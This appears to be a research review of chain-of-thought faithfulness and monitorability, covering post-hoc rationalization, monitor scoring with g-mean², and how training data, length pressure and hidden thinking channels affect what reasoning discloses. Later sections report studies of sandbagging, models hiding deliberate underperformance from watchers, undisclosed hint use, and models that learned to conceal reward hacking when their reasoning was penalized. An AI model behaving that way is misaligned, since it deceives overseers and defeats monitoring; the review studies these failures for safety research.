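In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning models after every sentence and made them answer immediately. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its answer in only 32% of queries. On average, it wrote about 760 more tokens after its answer had stopped changing.

How often the model's answer changed depended heavily on the task. Not counting changes that lasted only a sentence or two, it changed in 1% of cases for choosing a software tool, 33% for multiple-choice questions, 37% for writing a search query and 77% for mathematics problems. So when the steps involved calculation, the model usually didn't start with its final answer.

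Reasoning that comes after the answer last changes may still do more than justify it. A model that reaches 25 in the pen problem may then write many more tokens checking the multiplication without changing its answer, but the check could have found a mistake. The earlier steps may also have produced the answer. The clearest sign that a model chose its answer in advance is that the answer is the same before the first step and throughout the reasoning, as in about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions. Even then, the model may have reached it again by reasoning.

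*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a small classifier trained on a model's internal states could predict the final answer before the model had written any steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found after-the-fact rationalization on ordinary prompts in 15 leading models and in a model that had only been pretrained. This behaviour therefore doesn't require post-training, which fits the idea that pretraining text can teach it.

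None of these experiments compared models trained on different kinds of text. A model may settle on an answer early because the question is easy for it, regardless of its training text. Qwen3 often settled early even though its developers had trained it on long reasoning traces, so tidy solutions in the last stages of training can't be the whole explanation. Tidy solutions in the pretraining data could still have contributed.

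*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a different account of steps that leave out what influenced the answer. It argues that such reasoning is often not purely an after-the-fact justification. Training could teach models to leave information out, but a model may also omit it because mentioning it serves no purpose in the reasoning. In that case, the answer could depend on every written step and on something the steps leave out.

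### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied the share of worked-out text in a model's training data and then measured faithfulness or monitorability. The experiments on training data mixtures measured accuracy, loss or the form of responses, and most experiments on faithfulness tested models whose training data the researchers hadn't controlled.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) found that written steps had a larger causal effect on a model's answers if the model had been instruction-tuned or its pretraining data included chains of thought. This is what we would expect if training on worked-out text makes answers depend more on the steps. But the study compared existing models that also differed in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of that text.

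Fine-tuning has had mixed effects. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on two sets of reading and medical questions generally made it more likely to give the same answer with and without written steps, while GPT-4 hardly changed. As Bentham and colleagues showed, how often the two answers match is poor evidence of faithfulness. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tried three ways of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to be more faithful. Before fine-tuning, its faithfulness score was 0.40 on logic questions and 0.64 on algebra. Afterwards, it was between 0.38 and 0.49 on logic and between 0.60 and 0.65 on algebra, depending on the method.

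Training on problems from the same subject as the test doesn't necessarily make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), it raised accuracy but not the measures of faithfulness, one of which involved cutting the reasoning short. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) lists other ways to make reasoning easier to monitor, including training on edited traces and rewarding models with the help of a monitor, but it doesn't list changing the share of worked-out reasoning in the training data.

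A small version of the missing experiment could use the comparison task of Pengmei and colleagues. The task is suitable because models can learn to do it well with or without written steps, so their answers could depend on either the written values or an internal calculation. Researchers would train several models on the same questions, vary the fraction of examples that show the steps from model to model, and then have every model write steps at test time.

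Researchers could then change a written value. If Bob is the tallest at 72 and Chloe is next at 68, changing Bob's written height to 60 should change the answer to "Chloe" if the model uses its steps, and leave it as "Bob" if the model relies on memorized facts. If "Bob" became more common as the fraction of answer-only examples rose, the share of worked-out text would have affected faithfulness. To test the hypothesis about explanation after the fact, the researchers could keep that fraction fixed and put the answer before the steps in some worked-out examples.

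## Whether a reader of the steps can see what drove the answer

Editing a written step can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the answer also depends on something the steps leave out, such as the teacher's note that wrongly gives 28 in the pen problem. Researchers who study monitorability check directly whether someone who reads the steps can tell what affected the answer.

### Three kinds of test

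OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes a study in which Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations of monitorability, of three kinds:

- In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer.
- In a process evaluation, the problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that works only with certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
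- In an outcome-property evaluation, the researchers can check something about the result independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

None of these tests requires the written steps to match the model's computation exactly. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its steps aren't completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply that missing product can still follow them.

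### Scoring a monitor

The usual score for these tests is g-mean², the rate at which a monitor detects an influence that was there multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that there was none. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) gives the calculation for intervention tests, which has to allow for answers the model would have given anyway.

Suppose a model answers 28 to the pen problem in 10% of its responses without the teacher's note and in 50% with it. The note then accounts for 40 of every 50 answers of 28, or 80%. Suppose also that the monitor reports an influence in 60% of those answers. Its true positive rate is

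0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

with a maximum of 1. The true negative rate combines two groups. If the monitor correctly reports no influence in all the responses written without the note, and in 81% of those that had the note but gave another answer, the rate is √(1.00 × 0.81) = 0.90. The score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68. A monitor that always reported an influence would have a true negative rate of 0, and one that never did would have a true positive rate of 0, so both would score 0.

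The score is meaningless when the hint has no effect, so researchers leave out problems where the estimated effect is zero or negative. With few samples, however, an effect can appear by chance. If a model picks the hinted option a quarter of the time with or without the hint, and researchers take four responses each way, the hint will seem to work on about a third of such problems.

This problem produced a false alarm at OpenAI. During one large reinforcement learning run, the score on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little influence for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the responses to each problem to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this method, too few problems remained after about 600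 training steps to report a score.

A monitor can also see all of the reasoning and still fail to judge it correctly because the task is too hard. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer. The jury labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, it agreed with human experts 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have achieved by always choosing "correct". In one case, it accepted a claim that embedded null characters would cause a program to write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character.

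The same researchers tested a monitor on questions with a hint from an authority. The monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. A good score is therefore evidence about the written reasoning only if a monitor does worse without that reasoning. OpenAI made this comparison across its evaluations and found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did far better than those given only actions and outputs.

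### Longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and larger models

OpenAI's researchers found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Exceptions included a test of whether models admit to siding with the user in moral disputes, on which they scored very low.

The researchers also tracked monitorability during two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. They caution that two runs are a small sample and that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

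To study pretraining, the researchers trained a family of models of increasing depth and width, the largest using about a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest. They then gave every model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can reason more without writing. Among models of similar ability, a small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. The researchers call the extra computation and slight loss of ability that come with using the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

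In this experiment, pretraining scale means model size and the computing power used for training. The researchers don't report varying the kinds of text in pretraining, so the results don't show whether a larger share of worked-out text would improve monitorability, though OpenAI lists data sources among the things that might affect it. The experiment also has only one training run per size, and the medium-sized model did not fit the overall pattern.

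The finding about length suggests that the share of worked-out reasoning in training data could affect monitorability indirectly. Fine-tuning on a larger share of full reasoning traces can make responses much longer, and longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read. But OpenAI's researchers varied length by changing a trained model's reasoning effort. Models that write at different lengths because of their training may differ in other ways too, so the finding may not apply to them.

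### Which problems a model practises on

Xiong and colleagues varied the data used in reinforcement learning. They started from two models that had already learned to write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained copies of each on problems in mathematics, code or science, or on instructions with requirements that a program could check. They trained other copies on all four kinds, or on all except the instructions. The reward depended on the answer and on putting the reasoning in the right place, but not on what the reasoning contained.

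The table shows how much monitorability rose, averaged over the two models. The tests were mostly science, code and general knowledge questions with misleading hints. The early figure is the largest gain over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the late figure is the change from that peak by step 800.

| Training problems | Early gain in g-mean² | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
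| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that both diverse data and instruction data make reasoning easier to monitor. In the early phase, most of the benefit seems to come from the instruction data. Mixing the other three kinds of problem raised the score by 0.12, hardly more than mathematics or code did alone. Diversity looks more important later, when the full mixture raised the score by 0.09 and instruction data alone raised it by 0.03.

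Repetition could explain part of that later difference. All the runs were the same length, but the full mixture had 18,600 problems, while the instruction set had 5,000 and the science set 3,600. If each batch held 128 different problems, the model trained on the full mixture between five and six times, the instruction set about 20 times and the science set about 28 times.

In another run, the researchers trained on the other three subjects first and on instructions afterwards. This gave the highest peak scores, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the full mixture. But this run lasted 1,200 steps, 50% more than the others, so the order of the data may not explain the higher scores.

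Models that gave better answers were not reliably easier to monitor. Training on instructions alone made the smaller model considerably worse at other tasks but made its reasoning easier to monitor. Skill at following instructions did not predict monitorability either, so the improvement seems to come from the training itself.

Looking for an explanation, the researchers found that monitorability was generally higher at points in training when a model's next-token predictions were more certain. For the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation between uncertainty and monitorability was −0.82. They suggest that training narrows a model's responses to a few consistent patterns, much as models in *Echo Chamber* came to use one format. But both measures change during training, so the correlation does not establish that one causes the other.

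More monitorable models also attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and their answers attended less to the reasoning. The researchers warn that a model could do well on these tests by repeating material from the prompt, including the hint, without using its reasoning to reach the answer. As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores, but for the smaller model the agreement was weaker outside mathematics.

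The smaller model also scored lower when it trained on harder problems. After 400 steps of mathematics training, its average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with medium ones and 0.21 with hard ones. A model rarely solves hard problems, so it gets few rewards to learn from.

All these scores are somewhat uncertain because the researchers sampled only four responses to the hinted version of each question and kept every question on which the hint seemed to have any effect. They did exclude whole sets of questions on which the average effect was below 5%.

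The experiment is good evidence that training data can affect monitorability, but it varied the subject and difficulty of the problems, not the share of examples that showed their steps. The data consisted of problems and ways of checking the answers, with no worked-out or answer-only text, and the models wrote all the reasoning themselves.

### How often open models disclose a hint

If training matters this much, models from different developers should differ in how openly they reason. Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights in *Lie to Me*, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a citation of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the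 answer key.

Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an unauthorized answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer.

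Model size, measured by the number of parameters active for each token, explained only about 7% of the variation in disclosure between models (R² = 0.07). QwQ-32B disclosed hints 56.3% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters. Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does.

The evidence against size as an explanation for the variation is stronger than the evidence for training method, because Young doesn't calculate how much of the variation training method explains. Six of the models are listed only as trained with reinforcement learning, and they include the models with the highest and lowest rates. If training is responsible, the models must differ in ways that label doesn't capture. The share of worked-out text in their training data could be one such difference, but most of these developers haven't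 published enough about their data for anyone to calculate it.

Model family is also an imprecise guide to how often a model discloses hints. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model disclosed them 56.9% of the time, 24 percentage points below the larger OLMo model. The two DeepSeek models differed by 15 points.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. Between the two methods, Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, although Young says the ranking of models is stable. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet's task was to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's view.

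Models that wrote longer reasoning did not disclose more, either. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but ranked tenth for disclosure. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and ranked second. A single model may become easier to monitor when it reasons for longer, but length is a poor way to compare models with different training.

### Training a model to write less

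Long reasoning is expensive, so developers often train models to shorten it. Korbak and colleagues had listed this kind of pressure among the threats to monitorability. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested it on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Think. They used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure:

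- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens, so only long responses suffer.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any difference from it. The researchers tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group length penalty gives correct responses a higher reward the shorter they are than other responses to the same problem.

This gave five versions of each model, or 15 in all. The researchers measured faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning helped other language models predict its answers. The other models saw how the model had answered one question, such as whether a patient had diabetes, and predicted its answer about a similar patient, once without its reasoning and once with it. The faithfulness score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If the reasoning raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score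 would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

By this measure, faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions, mainly because the models had become so inconsistent that no explanation could have predicted their answers well. Before training, Olmo almost always answered yes for patients with glucose levels in the diabetic range and no for the rest. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes 91% of the time for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for those with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still listed glucose as the main factor. The faithfulness score on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

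Across the 15 versions, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (ρ = 0.87) than with changes in length (ρ = 0.46). Shortening the reasoning did not always reduce faithfulness. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

This differs from the kind of faithfulness that researchers test by editing a step. A model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next could still take each answer directly from its written steps, as the models in Xin's box task mostly did. The lower scores mean a reader can rely less on one explanation to predict the next answer.

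Monitorability declined less. In tests where the prompt revealed a user's opinions, training lowered g-mean² by at most 0.08, although some trained models wrote up to 70% less. Even very short reasoning usually began by summarizing the user's views. On medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis, the score fell by 0.1 or less for most versions. The exception was L1 with the 512-token target, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, for example from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

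Very short reasoning obscured the remark's role in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark. Among its responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the remark, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, and these cases rose from 11% to 37%.

The loss of monitorability depended more on how much the reasoning had shortened than on its final length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer who lowers the share of full traces in fine-tuning might therefore lose little monitorability until responses become much shorter. This is a guess, because reinforcement learning with a length penalty changes a model differently from fine-tuning on shorter examples.

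Longer reasoning may not be easier to monitor. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during reinforcement learning from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the smaller model's average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although its answers improved slightly. They think the longer limit encouraged rambling and redundant reasoning.

### Reasoning in private and in the visible answer

A reasoning model writes in a marked space, often called the thinking channel, before giving its visible answer. The developer may hide this channel from users. The thinking and the answer can differ greatly in what they disclose.

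Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the thinking and visible answers in responses from the same 12 models. Among cases where a model gave the hinted answer, words associated with the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the visible answer in 0.5%. The gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its thinking and in none of its 819 visible answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in both places most of the time.

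The word search probably exaggerates the gap. The lists include common words such as "consistent", "pattern" and "source", which are likely to appear somewhere in thousands of tokens of reasoning whether or not the reasoning is about the hint. A short answer is less likely to contain them, and it leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, someone who reads only the answer would clearly miss many of the hints that come up in the thinking.

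OpenAI found something similar when its researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced them. The replies helped monitors, but the reasoning the models wrote before replying helped more.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when a developer hides a model's thinking, asking the model to reason step by step in its visible answer is a poor substitute. Across six models, the visible reasoning differed from the thinking in features such as how much the model talked to itself, checked its work and backtracked. For some models, one or two features were enough to tell the two apart more than 90% of the time. The differences were larger on harder questions.

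When models knew that someone was watching, they hid deliberate underperformance better if they reasoned in the visible answer than in the thinking channel. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time in the visible answer and 8% of the time in its thinking channel, mainly because it left its intentions out of the visible reasoning.

Textbook solutions and ordinary web pages resemble a visible answer, while the long traces that developers use in fine-tuning train a model to write in its thinking channel. Adding more of one kind of text might change what the model writes in its answers but have little effect on its thinking channel, or the reverse. An experiment on the share of worked-out text would need to test monitorability in both.

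### Filtering traces for readability

Developers also choose which reasoning traces to use, and this can change what a model discloses even if the share stays the same. For example, Young reports that R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on examples, and that its outputs mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek's developers filtered and edited these outputs to make a more readable set of examples for R1. Later in training, they removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

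Qwen3's developers removed traces that were incomprehensible, that seemed to rely on guesswork, or whose reasoning didn't match the final answer. Removing mismatched traces could make a model's answers depend more on its steps. But removing visible guesswork could teach the model to present guesses as derivations. Suppose that 20 out of 100 traces reach the right answer by guessing, and that the guess is explicit in half of these. A filter that removes those 10 leaves 90 traces, including 10 in which a guess looks like a derivation and none in which a guess is explicit.

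All 90 remaining traces are worked-out text, so if the dataset contains only traces, the share is still 100%. In a mixture, filtering can change the share. If a developer starts with 100 traces and 100 bare answers and removes 40 traces, the share of documents with steps falls from 50% to 37.5%. To separate the effect of readability from the effect of the share, a researcher would have to replace the removed traces with readable ones, train a model on the new set, and compare it with a model trained on the original set.

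A filter can make reasoning easier to read, but it can't reveal an influence that the text never mentioned. No published experiment appears to have compared the monitorability of models trained on filtered and unfiltered traces.

### Rewards that depend on the reasoning

Reinforcement learning can change written reasoning more directly. If the score depends on the reasoning, the model learns to write whatever scores well. DeepSeek's developers rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. In the last stage of training, they also used a model to score both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness.

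Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, on reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. When the researchers penalized signs of this in the written reasoning, models learned to hide their intent and kept taking shortcuts. Anyone who relied on the reasoning could have thought the models' behavior had improved. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind on its models' chains of thought.

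Training can teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning without any change in the share of worked-out text. Suppose a response gets 1 point for passing a test and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. A response that passes by taking a shortcut then scores 0.5 if it mentions the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. Training on this score makes unmentioned shortcuts more common, even if every example the model had seen before showed its steps. The model could still write long, readable reasoning, but the reader would learn less from it about the shortcuts the model took.
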